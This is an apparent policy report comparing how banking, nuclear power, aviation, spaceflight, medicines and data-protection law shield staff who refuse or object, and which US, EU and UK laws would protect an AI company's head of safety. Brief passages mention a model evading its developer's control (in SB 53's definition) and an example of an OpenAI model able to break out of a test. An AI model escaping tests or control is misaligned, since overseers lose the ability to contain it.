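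Some people may not expect a complaint to achieve anything. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees are often unsure whether a regulator will investigate and worried about retaliation. These concerns match the formula's s, the chance that an objection succeeds, and d, the chance of dismissal. A head of safety with a guaranteed job might still keep quiet if the chief executive had ignored her last three memos.

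Protecting and rewarding people who report wrongdoing does not necessarily lead to many baseless complaints. In the 2007 version of their study, Dyck and colleagues found that financial rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous suits. But protection can have other drawbacks. In a laboratory experiment published in 2025, one participant played a manager who could embezzle money, and another played an employee who could report it. The two then played a game that depended on trust. The results suggest that protecting the employee could deter wrongdoing but could also damage cooperation if it led to more reporting. At an AI company, a product team that feared the head of safety might show her fewer early results.

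### Fraud, bank losses and dangerous models

Investigators can often establish whether accounting fraud happened by examining the books, and inspectors can identify many workplace hazards by comparing a machine with the rules. The head of safety's forecast about the hospital model is much harder to check. An AI company that made it easier for staff to object could count the additional objections, but it could not easily tell how many were justified.

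The fear of losing an income should discourage the head of safety in the earlier example much as it discourages a factory worker, so the effect found in the unemployment research probably runs in the same direction at AI companies. But unemployment benefits are worth a few hundred dollars a week, while she had $3 million in unvested equity. Protecting that equity could change her behaviour more than benefits changed the factory workers', unless she is already so wealthy that she can ignore the loss.

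Banking is closer to AI in that most of the loans and trades that ruined banks were legal, and risk officers had to judge uncertain dangers. But tail risk measures losses to a bank's own shareholders. Directors who care only about the share price have more reason to support a risk officer who prevents such losses than a head of safety who prevents harm mainly to people outside the company, such as hospital patients. A reporting line to the board could therefore achieve less at an AI company than at a bank, unless the directors also had a duty to the public.

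The financial crisis also tested dozens of banks at once. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they differ in so many ways that nobody could attribute one company's better safety record to its reporting lines.

An AI company could learn more from its own records. OpenAI abolished its minimum vesting period in December 2025, a change that protects only new employees. The company could check whether the number of safety concerns they raised then increased more than the number raised by longer-serving staff. The Hugging Face breach probably made both groups more worried, so comparing them would partly allow for its effect. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

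## How do other safety-critical industries protect the person who refuses?

Other industries have long employed people whose job includes saying no to their own company. A European drug maker can't sell a batch of medicine until a specialist certifies it, and a European bank can't remove its head of risk without the consent of directors outside its management. Lawmakers wrote many of these rules after disasters. None of the rules gives the objector every protection an AI company's head of safety would want, and several objectors have lost their jobs despite them.

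### Banking: consent before removal

*Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires a bank in the EU to get the approval of its "management body in its supervisory function" before it removes its head of risk. This means the supervisory board at a bank with two boards, and roughly the non-executive directors at a bank with one. A 2024 amendment extended the protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to write the amendment into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1619* (2024).

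The amendment, whose final text comes from the Council of the European Union, also lets all three heads go directly to those directors instead of through the chief executive. It ties control staff's pay to their own objectives, not to the results of the business areas they oversee. The board's remuneration committee directly oversees the three heads' pay. Under such a rule, the executive in charge of the hospital launch would no longer control the head of safety's bonus. But the directive also bases performance pay partly on the whole bank's results, and EU law generally requires large banks to pay at least half of senior staff's bonuses in shares or similar instruments. A head of risk can therefore still gain from a rising share price.

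A bank may give its head of risk a veto, but EU law doesn't require one. The European Central Bank asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) about lenders whose head of risk chaired the committee that approved loans. The EBA answered that he should not chair it, because he would then be responsible for decisions he was supposed to check. He can attend and object, and the bank can let him veto loans if the decision is made below the level of the management body and the bank has specified what he can veto and how colleagues can appeal.

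By this reasoning, Anthropic has given its Responsible Scaling Officer the wrong kind of role, since he and the chief executive decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate. An officer who helps make a decision may find that decision harder to criticise later. But a chief executive can ignore a critic more easily than he can ignore someone whose agreement he needs.

Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004, nine years before the EU rule. He said he had warned directors that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him in a reorganisation. A sales manager took over the top risk job and, according to Moore, had no experience of risk management. Moore brought a whistleblowing claim, which HBOS settled in 2005 on confidential terms. He went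 public in February 2009 in evidence to a parliamentary committee, a few months after HBOS needed a rescue. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the UK's financial regulator, resigned the next day.

Crosby denied that Moore's warnings had led to the dismissal. HBOS asked the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate, and KPMG did not uphold Moore's allegations. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. Moore's warnings mainly concerned sales to ordinary customers, while the heaviest losses came from lending to companies, so keeping him might not have saved the bank.

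The EU rule would have forced Crosby to ask the non-executive directors for approval. They might well have given it, since a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the board had failed to challenge its executives. A newer EU rule might have helped more. Supervisors of large banks must now be able to block or remove the head of a control function who lacks the necessary knowledge, skills and experience. A chief executive gains less from pushing out a difficult head of risk if the supervisor can reject the replacement.

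### Nuclear power: independence from cost and schedule

Quality-assurance staff at US nuclear plants check that engineers and builders have done safety-related work properly. Federal regulations require that these staff have the authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems and verify that colleagues have fixed them. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Companies can organise this in different ways, but the people responsible must have direct access to managers senior enough to act.

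An inspector can also have the power to stop work. Work can't continue past a mandatory "hold point" without the consent of the company's designated representative, and a plant that needs hold points must identify them in its documents. For example, a builder might have to wait for an inspector to examine the steel before pouring concrete over it. The inspector can't be the person who did the work. At an AI company, the same rule would prevent a researcher from testing a model she had helped train.

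The regulations also ban retaliation against employees who report a possible violation to their employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after telling the employer why it is unlawful. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and damages. The NRC can fine the company or suspend its licence. Employment and settlement agreements may not discourage staff from reporting violations, so a nuclear company could not lawfully use exit terms like OpenAI's old ones to keep departing staff from talking to the regulator.

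The law makes a pretext easier to challenge. An employee has to prove only that her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, according to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*. The company can still discipline her for legitimate reasons, but to avoid a remedy it must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If a similar law had covered the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, the company might have had to produce its evidence, which could have vindicated either side.

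Nuclear companies once argued that this protection covered only employees who went to the government. That would have left out many quality inspectors, who routinely report problems to their own managers. Two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions in 1984. In a 1986 letter to the utility Duke Power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held that employees were protected even if they had not contacted the agency, according to the NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*. Congress settled the question in 1992. The statute, reproduced in the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*, now explicitly covers an employee who notifies her employer of an alleged violation.

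This comes close to protecting the head of safety for her memo, because it covers objections employees raise as part of their assigned work. But she would still have to allege a violation, and no rule forbids the release of the hospital model.

The ban on retaliation did little at first for George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 1992, he found that the plant was routinely moving all its hot fuel into a cooling pool during refuelling, which its safety analysis did not allow for. He pressed his managers for more than a year before going to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and said he faced harassment for it. The agency's inspector general later found that NRC staff had known of the practice and had not stopped it.

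The NRC acted much more forcefully once the dispute became public. By the spring of 1996, all three Millstone reactors were out of service, and the agency would not let them restart until outside overseers had checked how the company treated employees who raised concerns. It also fined the company $2.1 million, then a record. The shutdown cost the owner far more than the fine, and one reactor never reopened. The NRC's response gave Galatis more leverage than any employment contract could have, but it came years after he first objected.

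The requirement for independence may soon apply less widely. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed letting companies choose a different, "internationally aligned" framework for quality assurance. The proposal follows an executive order of May 2025 that, according to the NRC, gave the agency 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations. It is unclear from the announcement whether the alternative would protect quality staff from cost and schedule pressure in the same way.

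### Aviation: company employees with the regulator's authority

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design and production on its behalf. These "unit members" can refuse an approval that Boeing needs, although Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had sometimes known about problems and not told the agency. It also disclosed a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Key FAA engineers also did not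 know how much more powerful late changes had made the software, so they could not object to the increase.

In December 2020, Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with unit members' certification work. Interference includes harassing, berating or threatening members, and assigning them duties that conflict with that work. The law also required the FAA to approve each new member and provide advisers whom members could contact directly. It ordered a review by outside experts, who published their findings in February 2024 (Koenig, 2024).

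Boeing had restructured the management of the unit by then. The experts found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, "particularly regarding salary and furlough ranking", according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. A furlough ranking can affect whom a company lays off first. The panel also found that the threat of retaliation influences how well unit members can do their work, according to The Air Current. Some members told the panel that managers had treated them differently, at times reassigning them, according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024).

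The panel's report, which the FAA published, also records that unit members doubted they could use Boeing's safety reporting systems without retaliation. Interviews like these show what employees feared, but not how often Boeing punished anyone. The 2020 law deals mainly with open bullying, so an employee would find it hard to use it to challenge a disappointing pay rise that had a plausible explanation. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

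### Spaceflight: two refusals and an open override

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown. NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's executives reversed it. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice president at headquarters signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

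McDonald's refusal was not binding, because Thiokol could get someone else to sign. After he told the presidential commission about the argument, the company demoted him. Members of Congress then threatened Thiokol's NASA contracts, and the company put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. Few safety employees can count on members of Congress to intervene for them.

NASA set up a new safety office after the Challenger disaster. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. Investigators found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding. They recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule and the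 sole power to grant exceptions to technical standards.

NASA adopted a version of the idea, and a disagreement tested it in 2006. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, both declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because foam might come loose again. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, so the foam endangered the vehicle more than the people. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but accepted that the crew could take refuge there. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

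Most risky launches succeed, so the safe return does not prove Griffin right. But Griffin had to overrule two senior people openly and explain why, and neither seems to have suffered for refusing. O'Connor kept his post for another five years, and Scolese later served as NASA's acting administrator. Neither man stood to lose millions in unvested shares, though, and a public agency with no shareholders may find it easier to tolerate a refusal than a company three days before a release.

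### Medicines: a signature for every batch

An EU drug manufacturer must have at least one qualified person, a specialist with a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a similar subject and practical experience of testing medicines. The qualified person certifies that each batch complies with the law and the terms of the product's marketing authorisation, its licence for sale. The company can't sell the batch without this certificate. It also can't have a willing product manager sign instead, because the signer must have the legal qualifications and be identified to the authorities.

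EU medicines law has no special rule against dismissing a qualified person for refusing to certify a batch, and it doesn't regulate the person's pay. The main protection is that the company can't operate without someone in the role. A manufacturer with several qualified persons could ask another one to certify the batch, but that colleague would be taking a personal risk, because authorities can suspend a qualified person who neglects the job and, in some countries, prosecute.

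Personal liability raises the financial risk of staying silent. In the formula for a single objection, objecting cost the head of safety $390,000 on average. Suppose that signing a harmful release would end a career worth $2 million to her. If a release has a 10% chance of causing harm, refusing to sign saves her an average of $200,000, even if the company overrules her and releases it anyway. She would then refuse if preventing the harm were worth more than $3.8 million to her, compared with $7.8 million without liability. Liability could also make her refuse releases that are almost certainly safe.

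US rules give the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs to a department instead of an individual. Every drug manufacturer must have one of these quality control units. Prosecutors can also charge executives who had the power to prevent a violation, even without showing that the executives knew about it.

This authority can mean little inside a company, as Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, found out. In 2002, the company sent her to help fix a factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, that the US drug regulator had criticised. She reported serious faults, including mix-ups of different pills, and urged the company to stop shipping the factory's products. The company ended her job in 2003, calling it a redundancy. She sued under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. In 2010, the company agreed to pay $750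 million, a subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs, and Eckard received about $96 million.

She received her reward seven years after losing her job, and she could claim it only because the government had paid for defective drugs. Her case is also unusual, and outsiders seldom hear about the batches that a quality unit successfully rejects.

### Data protection: an adviser whom the company may not punish

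The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. The organisation may not dismiss the officer for doing the job or penalise them in other ways, such as by blocking a promotion. However, the officer can't stop a project, and managers can reject the officer's advice.

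The EU's Court of Justice considered how far this protection can go in a case about Leistritz, a German engineering company. Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, a few months after the appointment, because it wanted to outsource the work. The GDPR only bans dismissing officers for performing their tasks, so it might allow dismissal in a genuine reorganisation. German law is stricter and requires a cause serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. In June 2022, the Court of Justice accepted the German rule, provided it did not keep an unqualified or negligent officer in place. A German court then held the dismissal invalid.

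X-FAB Dresden, a chip manufacturer, removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. In February 2023, the Court of Justice again allowed Germany's stricter rule. It also said that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. Germany's highest labour court ruled for X-FAB that June, finding that the two roles were incompatible and that this gave the company good reason to remove him.

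Under a rule like the EU's, which would only ban the company from dismissing the head of safety for doing her job, the company could give another reason, such as a reorganisation. Under a rule like Germany's, the company would need a serious reason to dismiss her, whatever its motive. But if she also decided how to train the models she assessed, a court that followed the reasoning in X-FAB might find that her second role justified her removal.

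### Signatures and job protection compared

The table compares the people with the power to object under each set of rules. General employment law may give them further protection.

| Objector | Binding signature | Removal protection | Pay rule | Personal liability | Regulator behind the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of risk at an EU bank | Not required; a bank may grant a limited veto | Supervisory directors must approve removal | Independent of the results of the areas overseen | Supervisors can remove an unsuitable head | Banking supervisor |
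| Quality-assurance staff at a US nuclear plant | At designated hold points | Ban on retaliation for reporting violations | Ban on retaliation covers pay | Penalties for deliberate misconduct | NRC |
| Boeing unit member | Yes, for approvals the FAA has delegated | Ban on interference by supervisors | No separate rule; Boeing sets pay | Can lose FAA authority | FAA |
| NASA technical authority | Yes, but the administrator can overrule it | Ordinary federal employment rules | Federal salary | No special liability | None outside NASA |
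| EU qualified person | Yes, for every batch | No special EU rule | No special EU rule | Suspension, and prosecution in some countries | National medicines authority |
| US drug quality unit | Yes, can reject any batch | No special rule in the manufacturing regulations | No special rule | Prosecutors can charge responsible executives | Food and Drug Administration |
| EU data protection officer | No | Ban on dismissal for doing the job; stricter in Germany | Ban on penalties covers pay | Normally falls on the organisation | Data protection authority |

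Lawmakers have seldom given the same person both a binding signature and strong protection from removal. The EU protects the jobs of banks' heads of risk and data protection officers, but managers or directors can reject their advice. It gives the final signature on each batch of medicine to a "qualified person", who has no special job security. Lawmakers may think the signature makes up for this, since a drug company gains little by dismissing someone whose successor must apply the same tests. At an AI company, a new head of safety could apply quite different tests.

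### What depends on a licence or an outside standard

A qualified person compares each batch with limits that a regulator has already approved. If a tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of its stated dose and a batch contains 90%, the sales department has little basis for disputing her refusal. The head of safety has no comparable limit for the hospital model. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position before the Challenger launch, because their 53°F minimum came from their own experience and wasn't an official launch limit. They had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe.

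An AI company can set its own limit, as OpenAI did with its Critical threshold, and can also change it. A drug company, by contrast, needs a regulator's approval to change the specification for a tablet.

A company that needs a licence to operate also risks losing it if managers override safety staff. A plant manager who ignores a quality inspector risks a shutdown like Millstone's, and a drug maker that sells uncertified batches can lose its permission to manufacture. The inspector can therefore warn her managers that they could lose the licence, instead of relying on their concern for safety. In the United States, an AI company doesn't need a licence to release a model, so an executive who overrules the head of safety doesn't put one at risk, though AI laws may impose other duties.

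Legal requirements limit whom a company can appoint to replace someone it dismisses. A new qualified person must have the right degree and experience, and a new head of risk at a large EU bank must satisfy the banking supervisor. AI safety has no equivalent legal qualification, so a chief executive could give the head of safety's sign-off authority to almost anyone.

Other parts of these arrangements can work without a licence. NASA had no outside regulator to approve its shuttle launches, but it gave two officials the authority to refuse and required its administrator to overrule them openly. A company could require its directors to approve the removal of a safety officer, or ensure that her pay doesn't depend on the launch. Studies of bank risk officers give little reason to think that the title alone would make much difference.

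An outside standard would also miss some dangers. Regulators can set limits for a tablet because they know what it should contain and how to measure it. If a regulator had approved a list of tests for AI models last year, it might have left out attacks on hospital software. The hospital model could then pass every test, and the head of safety would have to object to a release that met the official standard.

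## What does the law protect when an AI safety employee objects?

In most of the United States, a company that fires its head of safety for delaying a launch probably breaks no law. Her employment is at will, most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and releasing the hospital model is legal even if she is right that it is dangerous.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that no single federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Separate statutes cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most warnings about AI fall outside them. In their example, an employee had foreseen that an OpenAI model could break out of a test and had told a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

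California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has a stronger general whistleblower law than most states. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency or their own managers, even if reporting is part of their job. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break the law. It could therefore protect a safety officer who writes a memo objecting to a release or refuses to work on it, but only if she can identify a law that the release would break.

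### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires companies that train the largest AI models to publish information about catastrophic risks, and it bans retaliation against some of the employees who work on those risks. The worker protections took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

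The ban protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. The head of safety and her testers clearly qualify. A product engineer who came across the hospital flaws probably would not, and would have to rely on section 1102.5. Outside contractors are not employees, so they probably don't qualify either.

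A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

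The hospital model may not fit this definition. If criminals used it to attack hospitals, they would be directing the attack, and expert help to a human attacker counts only for the four kinds of weapon. The head of safety could argue that criminals who give the model a target and leave it to work are not meaningfully overseeing it. She would also need grounds to expect more than 50 serious injuries from a single incident, not from a series of small attacks. She needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she could be wrong about the danger and still be protected, but a court might not decide whether she had reasonable cause until long after she lost her job.

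She can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, which may be more useful. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If the framework required the safety officer's approval before a release and the company launched without it, she could report a violation without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Section 1102.5 would probably also protect her refusal to help with the launch, since the launch would break a state law.

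This protection depends on what the company has promised. An executive can't easily breach a framework that only commits the company to "consider" expert advice. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. At OpenAI, an employee might first have to show which document counts, because the company has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework.

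Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company can't use a contract to prevent these reports. But the list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, so the law would not clearly protect the kind of outside contact that OpenAI objected to when it dismissed the three researchers in October.

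Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, and the company must give her monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Luskin (2025) criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell employees their rights. Quarterly sharing is too slow for the hospital launch, though, because directors might not read Monday's report until two months after Thursday's release.

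The burden of proof in court is similar to that for US nuclear workers. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If the order put her back at work, her shares could start vesting again, though the company could still dismiss her for unrelated conduct. SB 53 lets an employee who wins recover legal fees and keep her other remedies under California law, but it has no specific provision for lost shares.

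No retaliation claim is publicly known from the first eleven months of SB 53. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because reports under the law are exempt from public records requests and employees may settle privately. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from January 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators dropped whistleblower terms from an earlier draft, but the state's general labour law already protects safety staff better than SB 53 in one important respect. Section 740 of the Labor Law protects an employee who reports an activity to a supervisor or a public body, objects to it or refuses to take part in it, if she reasonably believes the activity is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

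A head of safety in New York would therefore have a good argument that the company could not dismiss her for refusing to approve the hospital model. She would not have to allege a crime or predict 50 casualties, and she would be protected whether or not she was doing her assigned job. She could seek reinstatement, back pay and compensation for lost benefits. But a court might decide that possible attacks by unknown criminals were not a specific enough danger, and the company could defend itself by showing it had other grounds for dismissing her. Her colleagues in San Francisco would normally have to rely on California's law.

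Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Since January 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report what they believe in good faith is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act protects refusals more narrowly, because the employee must believe that taking part would break the law.

### The federal whistleblower bill

In May 2025, Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a U.S. Senate bill that would set a similar standard nationwide. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors, in any role and at any employer, who report security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced model, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health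 or national security.

This would suit the head of safety much better than SB 53, because she could report the hospital flaws without showing that they might cause a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal whistleblower law has used the same phrase for decades and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. But the company could argue that it had responded appropriately, for example by adding a filter against hacking requests, even if she thought the filter was useless.

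The U.S. Senate bill would protect an employee who takes her concern to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with power to act. Like SB 53, it would not protect disclosures to the press or to outside evaluators. It would not protect a refusal either, since it covers only giving information or helping with an investigation.

The proposed remedies are generous. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and have a jury hear it. If she won, she would get her job back with the seniority she would otherwise have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. She could not sign these rights away, and her employer could not force her into private arbitration, where colleagues and the public would be less likely to hear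 of the case.

Senator Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had backed the bill. It said AI companies had allegedly discouraged reports to the government by using restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. It had still not passed in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

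Other AI bills were also short of time. Senator John Kennedy, who was trying to pass a requirement for company-controlled "kill switches", said a broader AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Democrats then won control of both chambers. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so if the whistleblower terms are not law by then, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

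### Federal power over releases and state laws

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also let the government license independent organisations to assess companies' practices. Under the act, a safety employee could get a release stopped over the chief executive's objection, but only by persuading the secretary that the danger was both imminent and catastrophic.

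The same bill could weaken some of the protection employees have now. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, said in September that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

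SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive if federal law replaced the act's transparency rules, because the ban is separate from them, in California's Labor Code. The ban currently protects employees who report violations of those rules. Without the rules, a researcher could no longer cite her company's breach of its framework as a violation of Californian law. She would have to show a catastrophic danger to be protected, unless the new federal law covered her report.

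Trahan has since proposed letting states keep more protective laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and she might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The White House has also opposed states that want stronger rules. A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration called it "unfixable".

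The administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". A head of safety might also be able to warn the auditor or the committee, but if she were fired, she could not use the accord to get her job back.

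### Securities law and a stock market listing

Investors have had stronger legal protection than the public from companies that silence their staff. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling it about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards.

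In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had used similar terms. They alleged that its agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards, required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. No SEC penalty over the complaint is publicly known.

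The rule on impeding reports would not help an employee whose only concern was the safety of hospitals, because she would have no breach of securities law to report. But companies make claims about safety to investors. If an AI company told potential investors that it never released a model before fixing serious flaws, and its head of safety knew this was false, she might have evidence of securities fraud.

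Such claims matter more once a company lists its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if only to a supervisor. The employee must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case against the bank UBS, that she doesn't also have to prove the company meant to retaliate. She can seek reinstatement, back pay and compensation, and the company can't force her into arbitration.

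Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026, and OpenAI's staff would gain it if their company listed. A prospectus and regular financial reports also give employees many more official statements to compare with what they see at work. But the protection may still not cover some safety objections. If the company's filings warn that its models may have dangerous flaws, releasing a flawed model does not deceive investors, even if the head of safety is right that it could harm patients.

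### Europe's AI Act and Britain's health and safety test

EU law also ties protection to breaches of the law, but its AI Act has made more safety failures count as breaches. Under the act, companies must assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report infringements of the act. The directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen as well as those that already have, so a head of safety working in Paris could report that her company was about to release the hospital model without adequately reducing a known risk.

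She would need reasonable grounds to believe her information was true. If she then lost her job, a court would presume retaliation, and the company would have to justify the dismissal. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects disclosures to the press in some cases, such as when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

The European Commission's AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports about AI companies since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but European employment protections would do little for her because she works in California. Her report could still have an effect, since the commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. The commission has the clearest power over a release of any authority that might receive her report, but it could rarely use that power within three days.

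The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses pay more directly. The voluntary code, published in July 2025, helps companies that sign it show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, including giving risk staff enough independence, setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, allowing open challenges to decisions, and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused to sign. The code offers these signs as examples, not fixed employment terms, so a company could sign it and still pay its head of safety mostly in shares.

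British law has a simpler test, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London. A worker can report a likely danger to any individual's health or safety if she reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest. She doesn't have to identify a broken law. If the company dismisses her, she has seven days to ask an employment tribunal for interim relief. If her claim looks likely to succeed, this can keep her salary coming until the case ends. Compensation is uncapped. But the law protects disclosures, so refusing to sign without explanation probably wouldn't be protected.

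### One employee reports and another refuses to sign

Suppose two safety employees at the company believe the hospital model is dangerous. A tester writes to her manager and the state attorney general to warn that it could disable many hospitals at once. The head of safety tells the launch executive only that she is not ready to sign, and no published company rule requires her approval. The company dismisses both employees.

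| Law | Tester who reports the danger | Head of safety who only refuses |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | Protected only if she reports a suspected violation | Protected only if signing would help break the law |
| California's SB 53 | Protected if she has reasonable cause to believe the risk is catastrophic | No protection for the refusal itself |
| New York's section 740 | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific | Protected on the same condition |
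| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Protected if she reasonably believes the company has failed to respond to such a danger | No protection for the refusal itself |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (listed companies) | Protected only if she reports suspected fraud | No clear protection |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected if she reports a breach of the AI Act | No protection for the refusal itself |
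| UK whistleblowing law | Protected if she reasonably believes someone's health or safety is in danger | Probably not protected |

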